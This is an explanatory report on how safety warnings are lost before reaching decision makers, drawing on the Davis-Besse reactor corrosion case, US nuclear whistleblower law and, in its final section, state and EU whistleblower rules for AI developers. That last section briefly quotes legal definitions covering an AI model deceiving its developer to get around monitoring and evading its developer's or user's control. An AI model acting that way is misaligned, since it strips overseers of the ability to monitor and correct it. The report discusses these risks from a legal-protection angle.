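# Whistleblower protection channels and the risk information that reaches decision makers

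## How warnings are lost before they reach decision makers

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A reporting channel is a defined route for such reports, with a named recipient, rules for handling them, and protection for the person reporting. Both matter most where a few employees can see a hazard that outsiders cannot, as in nuclear power stations and, more recently, at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Decision makers are the executives, boards or regulators who can stop, change or approve the risky activity. They usually work at some distance from the hazard and depend on what other people pass along. US nuclear power provides a well documented case in which that information did not reach them.

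### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio accidentally discovered a cavity in the reactor's steel lid, known as the vessel head, when a tube under repair tipped sideways in metal that should have held it rigid. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, according to the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, written by a team at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities in the United States. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the job, still held back the coolant. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It cited a preliminary NRC estimate that the plant could have run for another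 2 to 13 months before the head failed.

The acid came from the reactor's cooling water, to which operators add boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head to carry the control rods. When a nozzle cracks, water escapes, flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Under some conditions, the acid corrodes carbon steel quickly. Staff could check for deposits only by pushing a camera through small openings around the bottom of the head.

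Engineers had been writing about those deposits since 1996. The most detailed account is the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Geisen*, which the NRC (2010) attached to a filing. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who oversaw the 1996 inspection, told superiors that the camera had reached perhaps 50 or 60 percent of the head, that some deposits were rust-coloured, and that staff could not fully carry out the plant's corrosion procedure. Goyal suggested cutting access doors, but the plant never installed them. The NRC task force found that the idea dated from 1990 and that company committees deferred it at least 11 times after it was revived in 1994. In 1998 engineers recorded an uneven layer of boric acid over most of the head. In 2000 the deposits kept the camera out of five openings. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of cleaning that year, put a hold on the head that required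 action before restart. David Geisen, an engineering manager, lifted the hold, stating that staff would remove all the deposits first, but they did not.

In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous nozzle cracks, the NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect every nozzle by 31 December or justify waiting. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which held the plant's NRC licence, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for spring 2002. Shutting down in January would have meant a 45-day outage instead of 34 days and a larger bill for replacement power, according to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006) with the company.

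The company's reply went through several drafts. Siemaszko first wrote that staff had inspected 95 percent of the nozzles in 2000, and that the size of the openings had limited the cleaning. Goyal questioned the percentage. It became "majority", and then, when a contractor asked what that meant, 90 percent. Goyal objected again. In the letter that went to the NRC on 4 September, the company stated that the narrow gap above the head "does not impede visual inspection". Goyal testified to having felt uncomfortable about signing the cover sheet, but signed it. In October the company sent nozzle counts, which a government expert later compared with the inspection videotapes:

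| Refuelling shutdown | Inspected or viewed, by the company's account (of 69) | Visible on the tapes | Visible well enough for the NRC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The court noted that the company had not distinguished nozzles merely viewed from nozzles properly examined, so the last column holds the company to a stricter standard than its wording implied. Even so, the 2000 figure is nearly double what the tapes support. The 1996 figure mattered most, because the company's risk analysis assumed that no crack could have started before May of that year and that a crack would need seven and a half years to become dangerous. The company admitted to the Department of Justice that the engineer who had carried out the incomplete 1996 inspection reassured the author of the analysis that this assumption was correct. That engineer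 was Goyal, who was also a source of the warning.

The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Its headquarters staff did not have an accurate account of how much of the head anyone had seen. They also did not know about the corrosion, although colleagues had evidence of it. During the 2000 shutdown, plant staff had written a report on red, lava-like deposits. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that at least two NRC inspectors had reviewed that report without recognising what it meant. The inspectors did not relay it to their regional managers, so nobody considered it in the 2001 decision, as Collins (2004), a senior NRC official, acknowledged in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*.

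How much blame the 2001 decision deserves is disputed. The Inspector General found that a wish to spare the company expense had largely driven the delay. The commissioners rejected this in the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), arguing that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that nozzle cracks posed no significant safety concern, that the cracks found later were within the range predicted, and that the staff had not known about the corrosion. This seems a reasonable defence on the cracks, but it also suggests that the most damaging loss of information came earlier. The disputed delay lasted under seven weeks, while the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years. A warning would have been most useful in the spring of 2000, when the plant was shut and the red deposits were plainly visible.

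The company later agreed to pay $28 million. A jury convicted Geisen of concealing facts and making false statements. Geisen denied knowing that the statements were false, and the trial judge called the case close. By then, the company had fired both Goyal and Siemaszko.

### Five links

The engineers in this story wrote reports, sent emails and argued over drafts, but the information still did not reach decision makers. We can treat a warning as a chain of five links, all of which have to hold. The numbers below are invented, and each is the chance that a link holds, given that the earlier ones did.

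| Link | Invented chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the danger and grasps what it means | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| That person speaks | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| The recipient records the concern fairly | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Managers pass it up without softening it | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| The decision maker acts | 0.8 | 0.28 |

Each link here succeeds at least 70% of the time, yet nearly three in four warnings are lost. The fourth link can also involve several steps. If three managers stand between the recipient and the decision maker, and each passes the concern on intact 89% of the time, it reaches the decision maker intact only about 70% of the time, even though none of the managers would think they were suppressing anything.

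At Davis-Besse, warnings were weakened or lost at almost every step. Some staff believed that dry boric acid on a hot reactor head was harmless, and some who had attended training on corrosion still did not know what red or brown deposits meant. Quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the head in 2000 without having looked at the head or the videotapes, so the official record was more favorable than the facts. The drafting of the September letter is a clear example of softening. When Siemaszko's hold did force a decision, a manager lifted it on the basis of a promise.

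The model leaves out false alarms. GAO found that plants typically write several hundred problem reports a month. Most of them rightly go no further than the people who can fix the problem. A channel that passed every report upward would bury the one that mattered, so channels need better sorting as well as higher pass rates.

### Fear and futility

At the second link, people keep quiet because they expect speaking up to bring harm (fear) or to change nothing (futility). The main harm they fear is retaliation, meaning damage to someone's job or career because they raised a concern. US nuclear rules call this discrimination. *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues, 1994), written by a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review team, describes both expectations. The team wrote that nuclear workers who bypass their employer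 and go to the NRC mostly do so because internal methods have not produced a satisfactory result or because they are not comfortable using them. Many workers also saw contacting the NRC as potentially "career-limiting."

An organisation can punish nobody and still hear very little, because people may stay quiet when they doubt that a report will lead to action. A rough calculation illustrates this. Suppose a person speaks when *a* × *B* is larger than *r* × *C*, where *a* is the chance that the report leads to action, *B* is how much that action matters to them, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is how much retaliation would harm them. In this example, *B* is 10 and *C* is 30, both invented values. With a 10 percent risk of retaliation and a 50 percent chance of action, *a* × *B* is 5 and *r* × *C* is 3, so the person speaks. If the risk of retaliation halves but the person believes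 that action is only 10 percent likely, the values become 1 and 1.5, and the person stays quiet even though speaking has become safer. The calculation leaves out the sense of duty that also leads people to speak.

What happened to earlier warnings also affects whether staff report new ones. Staff who see the same modification deferred eleven times may conclude that reporting is futile. The NRC task force also found that engineers did not always log problems, because managers often assigned the fix to whoever had reported it.

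A chilling effect is a perception that raising concerns is discouraged. Lieberman and colleagues pointed out that it can arise even where no retaliation has occurred, because co-workers rarely have all the facts. The opposite is a safety-conscious work environment, in which staff can raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. Fear of retaliation and the belief that reporting is futile both lead to an absence of reports, so it usually takes a survey to tell them apart.

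### Routes outside the line

Most concerns go up the management chain, starting when a worker tells a supervisor or files a problem report. Lieberman and colleagues considered this the best route when it works, because the person responsible hears about the problem at once and can fix it. But everyone along the chain may have a schedule, a budget or an earlier judgement to defend.

An internal channel outside the chain of command lets employees bypass their line managers while keeping the matter inside the company. In the nuclear industry, this channel is usually an employee concerns program, an office that takes safety concerns. The office may accept anonymous reports, where nobody knows who the reporter is, or confidential ones, where the recipient knows but keeps it secret.

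A report to a regulator reaches someone with legal power over the company. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls such a report an allegation, meaning a reported problem not yet shown to be true, and calls it substantiated if an inquiry finds it at least partly true. Workers' reports have led the NRC to order the shutdown of the Peach Bottom plant because operators were inattentive, and to halt a New Jersey irradiation facility where someone had bypassed the safety interlocks.

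Public disclosure, for instance to the press, puts outside pressure on the decision maker. It also gives the whistleblower the least control, since no recipient has a duty to investigate the concern or protect the whistleblower's identity.

The case for a second route is partly arithmetical. Assume that someone has noticed the danger. In the invented chain, the other four links give the ordinary line a chance of about 0.31; call this p₁. Give a separate office a chance p₂ of 0.40. If the two fail independently, the warning is lost only when both fail, so the chance that it gets through is

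1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − 0.69 × 0.60 ≈ 0.59.

Two mediocre routes together beat either one by a wide margin if they fail independently, but by less if the same cause often defeats both. Suppose that in half of all cases a single cause defeats both routes, such as fear of the site director, to whom both lead. To keep their overall success rates of 0.31 for the line and 0.40 for the office, the routes must succeed at rates of 0.62 and 0.80 in the other half. If they fail independently in that half, the overall chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.38 × 0.20), or about 0.46. If the line succeeds only in cases where the office would have succeeded anyway, the combined chance is 0.40, the same as for the office alone.

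Davis-Besse had backup channels for warnings, but they failed for some of the same reasons as the main one. Its employee concerns program, run by an ombudsman, apparently never processed a concern about how thoroughly staff had cleaned the reactor head in 2000, although the NRC task force thought it met the program's criteria. The quality auditors were organisationally separate from the engineers but worked from the engineers' report. The NRC was also less independent than it looked, because it shared the industry's expectation that boric acid on the head would form dry crystals and do little damage.

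When designing a channel, giving it independent access to evidence probably matters more than making it a separate office. In November 2001 Geisen showed NRC staff excerpts from videotapes of the reactor head, holding the remote control and skipping forward. An NRC specialist who had attended went through the same tapes the following year and, as the court recounted, saw "a lot more boron than we had expected".

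### What legal protection can change

Protected activity means raising a concern in a way that the law protects from retaliation. For nuclear workers, GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1997) includes telling an employer about an alleged violation, testifying in official proceedings, and refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is illegal. If an employer retaliates, the Department of Labor can order it to reinstate the worker and pay compensation, and the NRC can fine the company or act against its licence. Industry officials complained to GAO that a Department of Labor ruling also protected staff who went to the NRC or the media without first telling management.

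These protections mainly affect the second link, whether people speak up. They make retaliation less likely and less harmful to the person who suffers it, and they open reporting routes that an employer might prefer to keep closed. In the invented chain, the total would rise from 28 to 40 percent if people were certain to speak, but no law comes close to ensuring that. Lieberman and colleagues warned that even their proposed reforms would not necessarily shield an employee from retaliation, and that under the existing system a worker whose employer would not settle faced long and expensive litigation. Any compensation comes after the harm, if it comes at all.

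Goyal signed the September letter. Refusing to sign, and stating the reasons, might well have counted as protected activity. Legal protection could have made refusing less risky, but Goyal would still have had to decide to refuse.

Rules other than whistleblower protections address the softening of reports. Federal regulations already required everything the company sent to the NRC to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", and prosecutors acted over dishonest reporting years later, long after the cavity had become public. Protecting people who speak up does not help at the first link in the chain or the last. NRC officials told GAO that even if the inspectors had passed on everything they saw, the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern.

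## How US nuclear law protects workers who raise safety concerns

Federal law has protected US nuclear workers against retaliation since 1978. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act forbids employers to punish workers for raising nuclear safety concerns, and lets workers seek a remedy for retaliation from the Department of Labor. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids the same conduct and lets the agency punish the employer. A worker can use both routes at once, and the outcomes can differ.

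### Who and what the law covers

Section 211 covers more than the companies that run reactors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates these complaints for the Labor Department, publishes the statute's text in *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. The employers listed there include NRC licensees, licence applicants, and the contractors and subcontractors of both. The law also covers many Department of Energy contractors, but not those in the naval reactor program. Congress added the NRC and the Department of Energy themselves in 2005, according to the amendment history in PolicyRisk's *Employee Protection*.

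Protected activity includes reporting to an employer, testifying, refusing to break the law, and starting an enforcement proceeding or being about to start one, so an employer gains no legal advantage by dismissing a worker before the proceeding begins. The NRC's rule, *Employee protection* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, is a little wider. Its list of protected activities is expressly open-ended and includes giving the employer or the NRC information about "possible violations", whether or not a formal proceeding follows.

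Workers do not have to be right about a safety concern to be protected. NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* describes the aim as a workforce free to raise potential concerns "regardless of the merits of the concern". Both texts tie protection to legal requirements, however, so someone who thinks a fully lawful practice is dangerous is less clearly protected. The NRC has interpreted this connection broadly. NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* records that in 1986 the agency told Duke Power, a utility, that protected activity includes reporting "nuclear safety problems" to one's employer.

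That letter also addressed a licensee's argument that the law did not protect workers who raised a concern only inside the company. The NRC disagreed, and in 1992 Congress wrote protection for internal reports into the statute. Without that change, a worker who followed the usual advice and told a supervisor first might have had less protection than one who went straight to the government.

A worker who deliberately causes a violation loses this protection, unless the employer directed the act. A technician who falsified a record on a manager's orders can therefore still report it and claim protection. Employers can still discipline workers who raise concerns, as long as they do so for legitimate reasons.

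Under the NRC rule, no agreement about pay or conditions of employment may contain a term that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. This applies to severance agreements and to settlements of retaliation complaints. A company can pay a dismissed worker to drop a claim about the dismissal, but it cannot require the worker to keep the underlying hazard from the NRC. The word "discourage" probably also covers terms that stop short of a ban, such as a duty to warn the company's lawyers before speaking to an inspector.

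Employers must also tell workers about these rights. The statute requires them to post its provisions prominently in the workplace, and the NRC rule requires licensees to post a notice called Form 3 where workers will see it on their way to or from work. However, the 2011 edition of the NRC rule still directed complaints to the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, although OSHA had taken over handling them in February 1997.

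One less prominent provision separates the safety problem from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because the worker who reported it has filed a retaliation complaint. If the Labor Department later finds that no retaliation occurred, the NRC may not consider that finding when deciding whether the hazard exists.

### Seeking a remedy from the Department of Labor

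An invented case shows how the two routes work. Marta Kowal is an engineer at a nuclear plant. On 3 March she emails her manager, copying the department head, to report that technicians have signed off emergency pump tests they never ran. On 20 March she tells an NRC inspector the same thing. On 14 April the department head dismisses her, citing two missed deadlines. Her last appraisal was good, and other engineers who missed deadlines kept their jobs.

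Kowal has 180 days from the dismissal to complain to the Department of Labor. Before 1992 the limit was 30 days, which would have run out in mid-May. Suppose she files on 1 June.

| Step | Limit in the statute | Kowal's date |
|---|---|---|
| File the complaint | 180 days after the retaliation | 11 October at the latest |
| Labor Department completes its investigation | 30 days after filing | 1 July |
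| Labor Department issues an order | 90 days after filing | 30 August |
| Worker may go to a federal district court | One year after filing, if no final decision | 1 June of the next year |

A worker's case can take a long time to resolve. OSHA investigates first. If either side contests the result, a Labor Department administrative law judge holds a hearing and recommends a decision. The department's Administrative Review Board then issues the final decision. The losing side has 60 days to appeal to a federal appeals court. In March 1997, GAO recommended that the department set "realistic" time periods for investigating complaints and try to meet them.

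Since 2005, workers have been able to take a delayed case to a district court, provided they did not cause the delay in bad faith. The court hears the case afresh, without deferring to the department's findings. Kowal could use this route if her case stalled, but she would have to pay for a lawsuit before knowing whether she would recover the cost.

To win, Kowal must show that her protected activity was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, but it need not have been the only reason or even the main one. If the department head was annoyed about the deadlines but the pump email also influenced the decision, she has met the test.

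The company can still avoid an order if it shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Courts have described such evidence as making a claim highly probable, which is a stricter standard than the usual civil one, where a claim need only be more likely true than not. Suppose the judge thinks it 60 percent likely that Kowal would have lost her job over the deadlines alone. The company would win under the usual standard, but it loses here because 60 percent falls short of highly probable. Evidence that it had dismissed other engineers for similar delays would help its defence, but in this example it has none.

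The Department of Labor also applies these tests before it investigates. It must dismiss a complaint without investigating if the worker has not made a basic showing that protected activity contributed to the employer's action, or if the employer already has clear and convincing evidence on its side. The 1992 amendments added this screening step but otherwise mostly helped workers, according to the department's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*. A worker can lose at this stage because only the employer holds the documents needed to support the complaint.

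If Kowal wins, the department must order the company to reinstate her with back pay, and it may add compensatory damages. At her request, the company must also pay the reasonable costs of her case, including lawyers and expert witnesses. She may get her job back before the case is over, because the department must order provisional reinstatement once a judge has held a hearing and recommended a decision in her favour. The department cannot award damages until its final order.

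### Enforcement by the NRC

Kowal can also take her complaint to the NRC, whose staff first decide whether she has made a prima facie case, meaning that the facts she gives, if true, support a reasonable inference of retaliation. She needs all four elements set out in the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*.

| Element | Kowal's facts | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
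| She engaged in protected activity | The email about the pump tests and the report to the inspector | A complaint only about her pay or workload |
| The employer took an adverse action | The dismissal | A rude remark with no effect on her job |
| Those responsible knew of the activity | The department head received the email | Head office chose her for redundancy without knowing of it |
| The activity was at least part of the reason | Six weeks between email and dismissal, a good appraisal, lenient treatment of others | A written decision to dismiss her dated before 3 March |

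Employers can most easily dispute whether a manager knew about the worker's report and whether it was the reason for acting against the worker, since both concern what was in the manager's mind. Reporting anonymously makes retaliation less likely, but if a manager correctly guesses who made the report, the worker may struggle to prove that the manager knew. Kowal's email gives her a record of who knew and when.

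If the four elements are met, the NRC's Office of Investigations can open an inquiry, though meeting them does not prove retaliation. The office employs criminal investigators, and an inquiry can take up to a year. If the agency concludes that the company retaliated, it can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the licence. It can also act against the individual manager. When GAO described the penalties in 1997, a company could be fined up to $110,000 a day for retaliation by senior corporate managers, and less for retaliation by a first-line supervisor.

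Kowal would receive none of this money, and the NRC could not order the company to take her back. In 1977, before section 211 existed, the agency took the view that it could investigate and punish retaliation but had no power to give the worker a personal remedy. Congress gave that power to the Labor Department the following year. The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* records the NRC's position that it can punish an employer even where Labor has made no finding.

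Before investigating, the NRC may offer mediation, which it calls alternative dispute resolution. Kowal and the company would meet with a neutral third party and try to reach a settlement. Both must agree to take part, and if either walks out, Kowal can still ask for an investigation. If they settle, the NRC does not investigate the retaliation claim or punish the company for it. The agency treats a settlement reached through a company's own mediation the same way.

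Mediation could get Kowal a reference, a payment or her job back within months, none of which an NRC investigation can deliver. The NRC argues that an early settlement also limits the damage that a long dispute does to the workplace. But in mediation nobody establishes whether the department head retaliated. Kowal's former colleagues, who saw her raise a concern and then lose her job, may conclude that she was punished for it.

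### Reforms from 1994 to 2026

For the first decade of this system, the NRC largely left retaliation complaints to the Labor Department. Under a 1982 agreement between the two agencies, the NRC would not normally open an investigation if Labor was already working on the complaint, and it usually waited for Labor's final decision, which generally took longer than an NRC inquiry. In October 1993 the NRC told its field offices to open a case on every retaliation complaint, regardless of what Labor was doing.

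Three months later, Lieberman and colleagues published their review, NUREG-1499. They concluded that the two agencies' processes, as they then operated, did not sufficiently protect workers who complained of retaliation. In a May 1996 policy statement on nuclear workers' freedom to speak up, the NRC adopted a modified version of the team's recommendations and said it expected employers to maintain a safety-conscious work environment. This moved attention from individual acts of retaliation to the conditions in which people decide whether to speak. Unlike a rule, however, a policy statement does not bind companies.

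In its March 1997 review, GAO found that both agencies had made improvements but had not carried out other recommendations. It asked Labor for realistic time periods and recommended that the NRC monitor complaints more closely, coordinate better with Labor, and find ways to learn whether workers felt able to report problems. This last step was important because the agencies could learn little from their case files about people who had stayed silent.

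For a second report that September, GAO interviewed industry officials representing 52 of the country's 110 nuclear generating units. Some objected to facing two investigations of the same allegation and wanted the NRC to wait until Labor had ruled. They also suggested mediation for cases without significant safety issues and penalties for workers who pursued frivolous claims beyond the initial stages. Some alleged that workers used complaints to avoid poor appraisals or layoffs. Neither the officials nor their trade association had any data on how often this happened, and the NRC and Labor rejected the claim that abuse plagued the system.

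In March 2003, the NRC's commissioners decided not to make a good reporting climate compulsory. Staff had recommended a rule to oversee the work environment at plants, but the commissioners told them to develop guidance on best practice instead, NRC records show. The decision followed a task group's three-year review of how retaliation cases were handled. The group also considered a petition from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, to require that supervisors be trained in the employee protection rules. The agency issued the guidance in 2005. It describes how a company can encourage people to speak up, but creates no new requirement.

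Retaliation against an identifiable worker is illegal, and a company that retaliates can lose money or its licence. No specific rule prohibits a workplace where nobody dares to raise concerns, but the NRC can inspect it and send the company a formal letter asking for improvements.

Both parts are now part of a much larger revision of NRC rules. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directed the agency to review and revise its regulations, with proposals due within nine months and final rules within 18, according to an NRC summary. That put the final deadline in late November 2026. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* described the resulting proposal for reactors as an overhaul of licensing and oversight rules. Section 50.7 is in one of the main sets of reactor licensing rules, so the revision could in principle affect it.

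Changes earlier in 2026 gave no sign that the NRC was weakening these protections. On 30 March it amended a related rule that applies across many types of licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* now also forbids retaliation for activity protected under Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors. eCFR's *Employee protection* shows that a parallel protection for workers at nuclear waste repositories was still in force in August. Neither rule settles how final reactor rules affect section 50.7, so anyone relying on that section's ban on silencing terms would need to check the current wording. The Labor Department route is more secure because it rests on the statute, and only Congress can remove it.

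### What happens to retaliation complaints

Of the retaliation concerns that reactor workers brought to the NRC in 2024, 41 percent met the prima facie test, up from 39 percent in 2023. By 30 April 2025 the agency had substantiated none of the 2024 concerns, but most of those that warranted an investigation were still open.

In the NRC report, 26 percent of the 2024 cases that met the test had closed, and in 83 percent of those the worker had withdrawn after the agency offered mediation or an investigation. These percentages fit a total of 23 cases, of which six had closed, five of them by withdrawal. A later list, NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, also contains 23 cases for 2024, 21 at operating reactors and two at fuel facilities. If these counts are right, only one case had closed in any other way, so the absence of findings is very weak evidence of how the NRC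 judges cases that workers pursue to the end. The withdrawals are more worrying. The NRC does not give the workers' reasons, which could range from a new job to exhaustion.

The NRC offered mediation 18 times in 2024, and both sides accepted in eight cases. By mid-April 2025, one of those eight had settled, in a dispute that predated 2024, and two were still open. About half of mediated cases have settled in the past, but the 2024 group would reach only three in eight even if both open cases settled.

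Later figures are mixed. The first row below comes from adding up the NRC's site-by-site list. The other rows come from the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* and cover all types of licensee in fiscal years ending in September.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints at operating reactors that met the prima facie test | 22 | 28 | 21 | 8 | 7 (to May) |
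| Retaliation investigations opened | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | – |
| Retaliation investigations closed | 12 | 8 | 18 | 25 | – |

Complaints dropped steeply in 2025, but a few sites can change the total a lot. Ten of the 22 complaints in 2022 came from the new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, and nine of the 21 in 2024 came from two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar. Investigations kept rising in fiscal 2025, perhaps partly because that year began in October 2024 and included some of the earlier complaints. They were still little more than half the pre-pandemic average of 40 a year, according to *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise*, an analysis by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents licensees.

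The NRC has not published how many of the 25 investigations closed in fiscal 2025 confirmed retaliation. Morgan Lewis noted that the agency left out the number of substantiated wrongdoing cases, which earlier annual reports had included. The omission makes the system harder to judge, since most of the 2024 cases should have concluded by now.

### Whether the protection is hollow

People have long suspected that few workers win retaliation cases. Members of Congress told GAO they were concerned that the law, as the agencies applied it, did not adequately protect nuclear workers. In fiscal year 1996, the NRC's investigators closed 106 retaliation cases and found no discrimination in 96 of them. A worker who saw those figures might reasonably conclude that complaining was futile.

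Defenders of the system can reply that the cases with the best evidence tend to settle before they become findings. In a hypothetical example, 20 workers make a prima facie case, and ten of them really suffered retaliation. Employers settle with seven of those ten because they expect to lose. Investigators confirm two of the three genuine cases among the remaining 13. The official record shows two findings from 20 complaints, although half the complaints were true and nine of the ten wronged workers got a settlement or a finding in their favour.

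Some evidence supports this reply. Industry officials told GAO that they were increasingly inclined to settle before a complaint became known outside the plant, or early in the federal process. But NRC mediation in 2024 produced only one settlement, with two cases pending, so it cannot account for most of the 23 complaints. Private deals may explain some of the five withdrawals, and the figures do not include settlements at the Labor Department. The published figures therefore cannot confirm the reply, though it may be right.

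The other reply is that managers who fear the law retaliate less, and the cases this prevents leave no record. The best evidence for this is that some of the managers and lawyers GAO interviewed complained that protected activity had grown so broad that they had difficulty reassigning staff or cutting jobs. GAO also noted that a utility's response to employee concerns affects how much regulators trust the utility. Even if the complaints were somewhat exaggerated, this evidence suggests that the law affected employers' decisions in the 1990s.

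It is unclear whether the threat of NRC fines still deters retaliation as much as it once did. In 2025 the NRC proposed $203,400 in fines for violations of all kinds, none of them against a reactor licensee, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. That total is less than two days of the maximum fine that GAO described in 1997. Large utilities are probably deterred more by the prospect of back wages, legal costs or closer attention from inspectors than by a fine.

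Calling these protections "hollow" therefore seems too strong. The contributing-factor test and the employer's heavy burden of proof give a worker with good records a real chance at the Labor Department, and the worker can go to district court if the department takes too long. The NRC's process is weaker, at least from what other workers can see, because its cases are slow, many end without a finding, and it no longer publishes how many succeed. A private settlement may be fair to one engineer without giving her colleagues any reason to expect the same treatment.

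The St. Lucie plant in Florida shows that the retaliation test can miss management behaviour that discourages workers from raising safety concerns. Workers there brought six retaliation concerns to the NRC in 2024, and the agency closed all of them as unsubstantiated. None appears on its list of complaints that met the prima facie test. Yet an NRC team that interviewed about 75 people in the operations department that year found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to take nuclear safety concerns up their chain of command.

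## Which warnings from AI company staff the law protects

No federal statute protects AI company staff the way section 211 protects nuclear workers. They rely on state laws, most of them written for employees in general, and in Europe on an EU directive. Anyone drafting a law for them must decide whom to cover, which dangers count, who may receive the report, and which contracts to override. A narrow choice on any of these can leave a serious warning unprotected.

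California law matters most because most frontier developers have their headquarters there, as the Institute for Law & AI noted in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Two statutes apply. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry, and SB 53, enacted in September 2025, added a chapter that covers only frontier AI developers. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the text of SB 53 under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

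### Whom to cover

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the computers probably does not, even if that engineer is the only person who notices that someone has disabled a safety check.

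Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each one a written notice every year. If a company sends notices, staff can tell whether it considers them covered by whether they receive one, but if it only posts a notice, they may not find out until a dispute reaches court.

An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, none of whom appear in the final definition. The Institute for Law & AI called that broader scope close to ideal. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The loss of contractors seems the most serious. The person who asked what "majority" meant at Davis-Besse was a contractor, and AI developers use outside testers to find dangers that their own staff have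 missed.

Employees outside the covered group can still rely on section 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves intact. According to the text published by FindLaw, the section also applies to companies that use workers supplied by a labour contractor. An agency worker at an AI company may therefore have a claim against that company, but a self-employed consultant probably does not.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's definition of a covered employee. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act so that any employee may report a violation of the new AI rules. Since January 2025, under *Public Act 103-0867*, the general act has also covered contractors unless they meet all three of these conditions: they are free from the company's control, they work outside its usual business or away from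 its premises, and they have an independent trade of their own.

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions in any of its ten sections, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The original bill did, but an amendment removed them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded legislators to rewrite the bill based on California's SB 53, but the rewrite left out SB 53's whistleblower chapter. Hochul signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

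New York workers have more protection than this suggests, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law applies to AI companies as it does to other private employers. Since 2022 it has covered former employees and self-employed people as well as current staff.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has the longest list of protected people, including employees, former employees, job applicants, shareholders, the self-employed, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of that Act from August 2026. Each member state implements the directive through its own laws, so remedies vary between countries.

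### Which dangers count

Section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that, after a little coaxing, gives effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases it anyway and breaks no law by doing so, an employee who warns the government has no protection under this section.

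SB 53 partly fills the gap. A covered employee may report a lawful activity, but the danger has to pass two tests. It must be "specific and substantial", and it must result from a "catastrophic risk". The second term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

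- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

These limits exclude some serious dangers. A nearly certain accident that would injure 40 people falls outside the definition, even though a much less likely one that would injure 60 may qualify. Help with conventional explosives, an example the Institute also used, does not count however many people might die. A model that gives lethal medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, does not meet the "single incident" requirement. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it does not help staff who are worried about a lawful military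 use of a model.

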